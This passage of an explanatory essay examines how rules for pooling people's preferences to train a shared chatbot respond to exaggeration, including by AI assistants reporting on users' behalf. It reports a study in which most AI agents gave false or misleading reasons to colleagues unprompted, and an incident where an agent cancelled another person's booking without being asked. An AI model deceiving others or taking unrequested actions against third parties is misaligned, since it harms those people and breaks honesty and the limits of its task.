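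They did worse with more complicated rules. Under adjusted deferred acceptance, misreporting often backfired, even when the preferences gave some agent a chance to gain from it. Agents also misreported under top trading cycles, a rule in which applicants in effect swap priorities. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that misreporting cannot help an applicant. In most cases, Gemini's agents were truthful between 70% and 90% of the time under this rule. GPT-5.2's agents were less truthful when the places were jobs than when they were schools or nurseries, even though the problem was otherwise identical.

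The comparison between the first two rules is less certain because the paper's appendix prints the same instructions for both. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, since agents behaved differently under the two rules, but it leaves some doubt about which instructions they received.

Hoshino and colleagues did not test averaging, but on a single scale it is simpler than any of these rules, so agents with the same aim would probably exaggerate readily. They would need much less information than the researchers gave them. The results are more encouraging for the median rule. In the Milan experiment, only about a fifth of people's reports under that rule were exactly honest. An assistant that recognised honesty as the best choice could correct this, and the developer would learn more about what people want.

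### Whether an assistant will misstate what its user wants

Submitting a false ranking in that experiment was an ordinary move in a game. But if a questionnaire asks people what they want, someone who wants 0.6 and reports 1 has given a false answer. An assistant might strategically choose a number that will be averaged, yet refuse to answer a direct question falsely. If so, a developer could discourage exaggeration just by wording the form as a direct question about what the person wants.

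*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It describes a simulated company in which four employees let AI agents divide up their work. Two of them, Alice and Carol, had told colleagues in confidence that they wanted to avoid Bob, who had repeatedly harassed them, but one of the two had to work with him. Each agent could read its employee's messages, and another agent kept asking for concrete reasons. An agent could reveal the secret, refuse to explain, give in or offer some other reason.

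The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 20 agents for each. Of the 140 agents, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Some claimed, for example, that Alice was better suited to the other task when her messages showed she was unprepared for it.

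That is 79% of the agents that pursued the preference, but it is a poor estimate of how often an assistant would exaggerate someone's taste for blunt answers. The agents misstated the reasons for a preference, but the preference itself was real. The researchers also chose a reason serious enough to justify protecting the employee and removed most of the honest options. A contributor's assistant would be under much less pressure, since it could report the truth.

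Instructions made a large difference to whether the agents disclosed private information. When the instructions didn't mention confidentiality, about 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. A general instruction to keep private matters private reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific one reduced it to 1%. A clear instruction not to misstate a user's preferences might work as well, but this result doesn't show that it would.

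The experiment also suggests that people could exaggerate without deciding to. Taraz and colleagues describe an incident from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's booking, though he had not asked it to. Someone who asks an assistant to fill in a survey "so that the chatbot suits me better" might likewise submit a report of 1 without knowing it. Most students in the Karlsruhe donation vote seemed to be honest, but if people like them delegate the task, their honesty may no longer protect anyone.

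Companies already sell agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone, and a Google service that calls businesses to ask about prices. It argues that such agents should protect the user's private information and hold to the user's stated position under pressure. An agent can do both without lying. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to serve a user by choosing what to disclose while remaining truthful. The researchers checked a sample of 500 replies from each model for false or misleading statements, in case the agents had learned to deceive instead.

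An agent can help its user in a negotiation by withholding the highest price the user would pay, but withholding information helps little under the mean rule. If the form asks for a single number, an honest assistant can report 0.6 or leave the question blank, and neither moves the outcome as far as reporting 1 would.

A developer could train its chatbot not to recommend exaggeration, but users could ask another company's chatbot. The policy might then harm the people who followed it. Suppose everyone in the group of 60 and 40 has an assistant, but the assistants used by the 40 refuse to exaggerate. The outcome is 0.32, the same as if the 40 had no assistants.

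### When an assistant only partly knows its user

Before an assistant can report for someone, it has to find out what that person wants. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this with a model of two people who each have an AI representative. The representative starts with a guess about what people in general want. As its user reveals more, its report moves towards what the user wants:

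expected report = *λ* × preferred setting + (1 − *λ*) × starting guess,

where *λ* (lambda) is 0 if the user reveals nothing and 1 if they reveal everything. The outcome is the average of the two expected reports. Revealing information takes effort, so each person tries to minimise

(preferred setting − outcome)² + cost of revealing.

The table shows three cases calculated with the cost function −ln(1 − *λ*) from the researchers' simulations. Preferences in this model have no upper or lower limit, and the table gives them relative to the representatives' starting guess.

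| What the two people want | How much they reveal (*λ*) | Outcome | Average of what they want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and −3 | 0.89 each | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.67 each | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.81 and 0 | 1.2 | 2 |

Opponents reveal a lot, because each has to counter the other. Two people who agree rely on each other's efforts, and both get less than they want. In the last case, the person who wants 1 reveals nothing and still ends up only 0.2 from their preferred setting, while the other person ends up 1.8 away. Each would have been 1 away if both had reported directly.

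Chen and colleagues prove that representatives never bring the outcome closer to what the pair wants overall, measured by the sum of the squared distances. Representatives can still be worthwhile if participating in person takes a lot of time. As AI systems need less information to represent someone well, delegation becomes attractive to people with more unusual preferences.

People in this model decide how much to tell their representative but never lie to it. The representatives mistakenly make unusual preferences look more ordinary, which is the opposite of exaggeration. This could hurt a minority even if every assistant were honest. Suppose that everyone in the group of 60 and 40 uses an assistant that starts by guessing 0.3, the most common preference, and gives this guess a 30% weight. The 60 still report 0.3, but the 40 now report 0.65 instead of 0.8. The outcome falls from 0.50 to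 0.44, and the minority's protection falls from 0.20 to 0.14. The outcome would not change if the starting guess were 0.5, the average of everyone's preferences.

A strategic assistant avoids this problem because it reports 1 whether it estimates that its user wants 0.65 or 0.8. It therefore needs less information about its user than an honest assistant does, which gives people who dislike sharing personal details another reason to let an assistant exaggerate for them.

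### Better and worse tools in hiring

Job applicants already use AI to improve their standing under a rule they can't see. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 57% of respondents admitted using AI to create a résumé, and examines what happens when some applicants have a better tool than others.

Cohen and colleagues model a résumé as a combination of substance, such as years of experience, and style, such as the quality of the writing. An AI tool keeps the substance but replaces the style with its own, and the results vary between attempts. Applicants submit the original or the rewrite, whichever scores higher. The employer sets a threshold that admits as many qualified applicants as possible without admitting any unqualified ones. The two groups of applicants are equally qualified, but one has a better tool. Cohen and colleagues prove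 that members of that group are always at least as likely to pass as equally qualified people in the other.

Their remedy is for the employer to rewrite every submitted résumé with its own AI tool and count the higher of the two scores. Suppose that a qualified applicant's original résumé falls short of the threshold. A good tool would lift it over the threshold 50% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the employer's own rewrite succeeds 40% of the time, the chances become:

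- with the good tool, 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%;
- with the poor tool, 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%.

The gap shrinks to 18 points and both applicants do better, as long as the employer can keep the same threshold. The employer can keep it if its tool is no better than the best one applicants have. A stronger tool might lift unqualified applicants over the threshold and force the employer to raise it.

If each rewrite had the same independent chance of success, further rewrites would shrink the gap towards zero, and five would leave a gap of about 2 points in this example. But the researchers found that a second rewrite by the same model changed résumés very little, so extra rounds would probably help less than this.

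They tested the remedy on 520 real résumés, half from project managers and half from designers, using open-source software that scores résumés against a job description. They randomly assigned half the résumés to a group with GPT-4o, which was also the employer's tool. The table shows the results when the other group had no AI, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini.

| Job and weaker group's tool | Qualified applicants who passed, without and with the remedy | Gap between groups, without and with the remedy |
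| --- | --- | --- |
| Project manager, no AI | 11%, 14% | 10 points, 5 points |
| Project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9%, 11% | 9 points, 8 points |
| Project manager, GPT-4o mini | 12%, 13% | 4 points, 3 points |
| Designer, no AI | 22%, 38% | 27 points, 1 point |
| Designer, GPT-3.5 | 26%, 30% | 15 points, 8 points |
| Designer, GPT-4o mini | 33%, 36% | 0 points, 1 point |

The remedy helped most when the weaker group had no AI. A good free tool had much of the same effect without any help from the employer. GPT-3.5 was the free model when OpenAI first released GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini later replaced it. That change alone removed more than half of the gap for both jobs. But as Cohen and colleagues point out, the gap could widen again whenever a company releases a paid model that is much better than its free one.

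### How far hiring resembles averaging

A better tool writes a better résumé, but under the mean rule on a single scale, no tool can improve on a report of 1. Hiring is therefore a better guide to the effect of having no assistant than of having a cheap one. Tool quality matters more when features compete, as in the Karlsruhe budget experiment, where the obvious exaggeration could earn a participant less than an honest report. A weak assistant that recommended that exaggeration could have left its user worse off than having no assistant.

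The quality of the tool also matters in bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for the company's employees. The 69 participants each had a budget of $100, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. AI Directory reports that the company ran four versions of the market, three of them for research. In the one that counted, everyone had the most advanced model.

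VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers with the stronger model, Opus, earned an average of $2.68 more per item than those with the weaker model, Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The 186 deals averaged a little over $21, so the advantage was more than a tenth of the average price. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they were doing worse. Contributors to a shared model would find it even harder to notice, since they all get the same outcome and can't see each other's reports.

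A developer using the mean rule could apply a close equivalent of the employer's remedy by exaggerating on everyone's behalf, turning each report above the outcome into 1 and each report below it into 0. If only the 60 had exaggerated, their reports would stay at 0, much as a second rewrite barely changes a résumé. The other 40 reports would move to 1, raising the outcome from 0.32 to 0.40. The 40 would no longer be at a disadvantage for being less strategic, but the outcome would still be below the 0.50 that honest reports would give.

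An employer also has an advantage over a developer, because some hiring decisions have a right answer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. They then checked how often an AI screener chose the better applicant. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 96% of the time. A developer can't construct a similar test for preferences, because a report of 1 looks the same whether the contributor wants 1 or 0.6.

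Neither experiment with unequal tools shows who would have the better tools. Cohen and colleagues assigned the résumés at random, and all of Anthropic's participants worked for the company. Even if richer or better-educated people did have better assistants, a minority would lose protection only if those people also tended to want something different from the minority. Someone who pays for an assistant because they use chatbots all day may well have different tastes from someone who uses one occasionally. A developer could look for such a difference by asking paying and non-paying users a question where they gain nothing by exaggerating, then comparing their answers.

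## Rules that reduce the reward for exaggerating and what they cost a minority

A developer can't tell an exaggerated report from an honest one, but it can choose a rule under which exaggeration achieves less. On a single scale, the median rule removes the reward for exaggerating. But in the group where 60 people want a setting of 0.3 and 40 want 0.8, the median is 0.3 whoever is strategic, so the 40 have no influence on the setting. Other rules fall between the mean and the median, use chance, or have the system exaggerate every contributor's report.

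### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

A trimmed mean discards the same number of reports from each end and averages the rest. The table compares the mean and the median with a trimmed mean that drops the 20 lowest and 20 highest of 100 reports. The last column is for the group where 45 people want 0.3, 10 want 0.5 and 45 want 0.7, and only those who want 0.3 are strategic.

| Rule | 60 and 40, nobody strategic | Only the 40 | Everyone | Only the 60 | 45, 10 and 45, one side strategic |
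| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.365 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

None of these rules is always better for a minority. The 40 people who want 0.8 do best under the plain mean in all four cases. The 45 who want 0.7 do best under the median, and trimming hardly helps them because it discards only 20 of the 45 reports of 0 from the other side.

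Trimming works well against a small number of exaggerators. If 20 of the 60 report 0 and everyone else is honest, the trimmed mean stays at 0.47, because the rule would have dropped 20 low reports anyway. Each further exaggerator lowers the outcome by 0.005, compared with 0.003 under the plain mean, because the trimmed mean averages only 60 reports.

Even when nobody exaggerates, trimming hurts the minority by lowering the outcome from 0.50 to 0.47, about as much as 11 exaggerators would lower the plain mean. If the 40 contributors in the minority are honest, trimming is better for them than the plain mean only when between 12 and 33 of the 60 in the majority exaggerate.

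A minority no larger than the trimmed share loses all its influence. If 20 people want 1 and 80 want 0.3, trimming removes all 20 high reports and the outcome is 0.3, whereas averaging honest reports would have given 0.44.

### Trimming when everyone is strategic

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, work out what happens to a trimmed mean when everyone is strategic. Any outcome can be an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium can't be used to predict the result. If everyone reports 0.9, for example, nobody can change the outcome alone, because the rule discards any single report that differs. The economists therefore look for a strong equilibrium, in which no group of people can gain by changing their reports together.

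In a strong equilibrium, people exaggerate just as they do under the plain mean, unless the rule drops everything except the middle report. The outcome is the median of a list that contains all *n* preferred settings and *n* − 1 fixed values,

*κⱼ* = (*j* − *ω*) / (*n* − 2*ω*), for *j* = 1, 2, …, *n* − 1,

where *n* is an odd number of people and *ω* is the number of reports dropped at each end. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. With five people and no trimming, the fixed values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Dropping one report at each end changes them to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Dropping two changes them to 0, 0, 1 and 1, which leaves the median preferred setting in the middle of the list.

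In one of the paper's examples, five people want settings of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. If all are strategic, the mean gives 0.4, the trimmed mean gives 0.33 and the median gives 0.25. Louis and colleagues prove that more trimming never moves the strategic outcome away from the median preferred setting or closer to the middle of the scale.

Trimming therefore weakens the protection that averaging gives some minorities, but partly restores the protection that other minorities lose under averaging. In the earlier group where 40 people want 0.3, 45 want 0.7 and 15 want 1, averaging hurts the 15. When everyone is strategic, dropping the 20 lowest and 20 highest reports raises the outcome from 0.6 to 0.67, close to the 0.7 that the median gives.

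### Students in Cyprus and ski judges

Louis and colleagues tested these predictions on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100, and each member earned more the closer the group's number was to one the researchers had assigned them. A third of the students used the mean, a third used a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest reports, and a third used the median. The table shows average distances in points.

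| Distance | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the outcome to the group's median assigned number | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| From the outcome to the average assigned number | 8.45 | 8.21 | 11.24 |
| From a person's report to their own number | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |

Dropping two of the five reports did not significantly change how far people misreported overall, although those with the most extreme numbers misreported slightly less. It pulled the outcome towards the median, as the theory predicts. It did not bring the outcome closer to the average of what people wanted, as a developer would hope trimming would do.

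These students had unusually good conditions for acting strategically. They played up to 80 rounds, knew everyone's assigned number, and had at least 20 seconds to watch the others' votes change on screen and revise their own. The researchers also chose sets of numbers for which the three rules should give different results, so the differences between rules would probably be smaller in a typical group.

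In the 2023 version of the paper, Louis and colleagues report that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of whoever does worst. Both effects occur in the group of 60 and 40 when everyone is strategic. Trimming moves the outcome from 0.40 to 0.33, which reduces the average distance from what people want from 0.22 to 0.21 but increases the distance for the 40 from 0.40 to 0.47.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 judges' scores from freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five judges' scores. Since then, panels have usually had six judges, and the highest and lowest scores have been dropped. Before the change, judges scored skiers from their own country higher than the other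 judges did, by an average of 0.43 points out of 100 for men and 0.58 for women. Afterwards, they scored compatriot men an average of 0.10 points lower than the other judges did and compatriot women 0.21 points higher. In the researchers' statistical models, the favouritism was statistically significant before the change and mostly insignificant after it.

The two findings are compatible. Each judge on a panel comes from a different country, so at most one has a compatriot to favour, and trimming neutralises a single exaggerator well. In Cyprus, however, several members of a group usually wanted to shift the result in the same direction.

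The judges also had reputations to protect, because the official results show whose scores were discarded. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges may want to avoid being identified this way. An anonymous contributor has no such worry. Trimming may not explain the whole improvement, because the panels grew at the same time and, a season later, software began to flag large gaps between scores.

### Choosing one contributor at random

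A developer could instead pick one contributor at random and give the model the setting that person reported. This rule is strategyproof, meaning nobody can do better than reporting the setting they want, because a report matters only if the rule picks that contributor, and then it alone decides the outcome.

Each group's chance of deciding equals its share of the contributors. With 60 people at 0.3 and 40 at 0.8, the expected outcome is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.50, however many people are strategic. In expectation, the minority gets the same outcome as it would from averaging if everyone were honest.

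But in this group the lottery always produces 0.3 or 0.8, never 0.50. The 40 people who want 0.8 end up 0.3 away on average under either the lottery or honest averaging, but they do worse under the lottery if one large miss is worse for them than several small ones. If one person in 100 wants 1, there is a 1% chance that everyone gets 1. The uncertainty is worst for people in the middle. In the group where 45 people want 0.3, 10 want 0.5 and 45 want 0.7, honest averaging gives the ten the 0.5 they want, but the lottery gives them 0.3 or 0.7 nine times out of ten.

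An organiser can still recruit under random selection, but the effect is limited. If 21 new people who want 0.8 join the 60 and 40, the expected outcome rises only to 0.55, as it does under the plain mean.

### One model with the same average effect

A developer doesn't have to hold an actual lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give every contributor the same expected benefit, as long as an answer's value to each person is a weighted sum of its features, as in the model that Kleine Buening and colleagues use. For a question *z* with two possible answers, let *α_z* be the difference between their features. A model with parameters *θ* gives the first answer with probability σ(*α_z* · *θ*), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. The model's "impact" is the average, over the questions that users ask, of

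*α_z* × (σ(*α_z* · *θ*) − ½).

Impact measures how much more of each feature users get than they would if the model chose between answers by coin toss. A person's benefit is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

Because benefits add up in this way, a lottery among several models is worth the same to each person as a single model whose impact is the average of the models' impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a model exists unless the average impact is at the very edge of what is possible, in which case a model can come as close to it as one likes. The developer works out the impact of each contributor's ideal model, averages these impacts and finds parameters that produce that average.

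The resulting chatbot compromises by varying its answers. On a single question that divides people 60 to 40, it gives the majority's answer 60% of the time. With many questions, it has the same overall effect on each person as the lottery, but its mix of answers may differ on some questions. No single draw decides the model's behaviour for everyone, but a user who wants a steady setting of 0.5 still doesn't get one.

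Random selection belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules that the researchers call voting by issues. The developer reduces each person's reported preferences to a vote for one of two answers to each question, then combines the votes on each question separately. Extra votes for an answer must never make it less likely, and if everyone votes for an answer, the model must give it. A person's vote on one question doesn't affect the answers to the others, so voting honestly on every question is always best.

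The developer still has to choose how to combine the votes, and that choice matters a lot to a minority. Suppose 40 people in 100 always disagree with the other 60. If the majority's answer always wins, the 40 never get the answer they want, as under the median rule. If the model gives each answer in proportion to its votes, they get it 40% of the time. Both versions are strategyproof, so a developer can resist exaggeration without ignoring minorities.

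Both versions also ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer blunt answers, by 0.1 each, and ten strongly prefer gentle ones, by 1 each. Gentle answers are better for the group, by 10 to 9, but the proportional version makes the chatbot blunt 90% of the time, which is worse in total than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, because random selection ignores strength of preference, the fraction of attainable welfare it loses has no useful upper limit.

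### What random selection cost on real choices

The researchers used four datasets of people's choices between two options to estimate the actual loss. They compared random selection with the model that would give the highest total benefit if everyone's true preferences were known.

| What people chose between | Average lead of the more popular option | Benefit lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who need a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
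| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in a traffic accident | 41 points | 41.8% |

Random selection came closest to the ideal model where people mostly agreed and fell furthest short where they were divided, which is also where they have most reason to exaggerate. But this comparison is harsh, because a developer can't build the ideal model without honest reports of how strongly people feel, and contributors who exaggerate don't provide them.

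Random selection, the ideal model and ordinary training each left some of the people who compared chatbot answers worse off than a coin toss would have. When the researchers assumed that people chose very consistently, benefits varied less from person to person under random selection than under the ideal model or ordinary training.

These results depend on the assumption that preferences are weighted sums of features. The researchers checked it by adding the square of each feature, so that a person could prefer a moderate amount of something. Adding the squares clearly improved predictions of people's choices only for the kidney patients. A developer that wrongly ignored the squares would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of the benefit across the four collections. The method also requires knowing what each person would choose on every question, which is a larger problem because real contributors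 answer only a few.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a way to protect minorities directly. The developer maximises the total benefit while keeping everyone's benefit at or above a fixed level, which gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. With the chatbot answers, this removed the harm to the worst-off people but lowered the average benefit somewhat, and a few people accounted for most of that reduction. But the extra weight depends on what people report, and the strictest version works like MaxMin-RLHF, which a strategic rater can manipulate.

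### Sharing answers in proportion to support

Ordinary ratings don't contain enough information for exact random selection. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. In both groups every comparison between two answers splits 50–50, so a developer that sees only the pooled comparisons can't tell the groups apart, even though B is the favourite of half the second group and of nobody in the first.

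*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a method that comes as close as it can, called population-proportional alignment. For each answer, the developer finds the share of people who prefer it to each rival and takes the lowest of these shares. At most that share of people can have the answer as their favourite. The model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to its lowest share. With two answers and a 60–40 split, it gives them exactly 60% and 40% of the time. In the three-answer groups above, the lowest share is a half for every answer, so the model gives each one a third of the time, including the one that is nobody's favourite.

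The method isn't strategyproof, as another example with three answers shows:

- 40 people rank A first, then C, then B;
- 40 rank B first, then C, then A;
- 20 rank C first, then B, then A.

If everyone is honest, the model gives A 29% of the time. If the first 40 people pretend to prefer B to C, A's share rises to 33%, but the share of B, the answer they like least, rises from 29% to 50%. Someone who cares only about A still gains.

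What the method does guarantee is a limit on how far a group with a common favourite can raise it by misreporting. If the group's share of the population is *w*, the probability of its favourite can't exceed

(*w* + 1)/2.

The limit is 70% for a group that makes up 40% of the population and 55% for one that makes up 10%. A tighter limit often applies. Misreporting can't raise a group's favourite above 50% if the group is less than half of the population and its favourite would lose to at least one rival in an honest vote. Under ordinary RLHF, by contrast, a minority can sometimes make its favourite the only answer the model gives.

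In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and by only 0.09 points under one version of the new method. The basic version gave every group's favourite film at least about half of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some groups' favourites nothing. But people preferred the basic version's recommendations to a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

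The protection was much weaker when the researchers trained a small language model to say which of ten colours people preferred. The worst-served group got only about 9% of its proportional share, although the standard method gave it almost nothing.

### Teaching everyone to exaggerate

A developer that wants to keep the mean rule could tell every contributor how to use it to their advantage, much as the leader of the West Zone Parents Group wanted Boston to inform parents.

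Good advice, like giving everyone an AI assistant, would help the minority of 40 if the 60 had been the only ones exaggerating. But if most people had been honest, the advice would hurt the minority by lowering the outcome from close to 0.50 to 0.40. People who consider exaggeration dishonest would also ignore the advice.

Good advice is also harder to give when features compete, as in the Karlsruhe budget experiment. Puppe and Rollmann point out that three or more projects can produce several equilibria, and that in some of them a different division would have made some people better off and no one worse off. A developer would have to decide which equilibrium to steer people towards, and a wrong choice could leave everyone worse off.

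### Exaggerating on everyone's behalf

Another option is to ask people what they want and have the system exaggerate for them. LeGrand and Cytron, in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, designed such a system for websites that average users' ratings. It builds on declared-strategy voting, an idea from 1996 in which voters state their preferences and a computer votes strategically for them.

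The system starts with a vote of 0 for everyone. Beginning with the person who gave the highest rating, it changes each person's vote to whatever brings the average closest to the rating they gave. LeGrand and Cytron illustrate this with five critics' ratings of the film *Videodrome*, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rating given | Vote the system casts |
| --- | --- |
| 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 |
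| 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 |

The average of the votes is 0.7, while the ratings have a mean of 0.716 and a median of 0.8. One pass through the list is enough, because nobody would want to change their vote afterwards. The median of the ratings pooled with the fractions 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 is also 0.7, and this is the rule that Freeman and colleagues studied.

LeGrand and Cytron prove that nobody can gain by misreporting to this system. Someone who exaggerates their rating changes nothing, because the system already moves their vote as far as would help them. The system can also act like the median if it is allowed to cast votes far outside the scale. With votes from −99 to 100, the film's score becomes 0.8.

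For the group of 60 and 40, the system fixes the outcome at 0.40. The minority keeps half the protection it would get from honest averaging, and the 60 can't take that half away by learning to exaggerate.

Whether the 40 should welcome this system depends on how honest the others would be without it. If the 40 report honestly under the plain mean, the outcome falls below 0.40 only if at least 34 of the 60 exaggerate. Only 5 in 74 of the Karlsruhe students who divided real donations said they had misreported. If the 60 behaved like those students, four or five of them would exaggerate and the mean would stay close to 0.49. In that case, exaggerating on everyone's behalf would remove almost half of the protection the minority would have under the plain mean.
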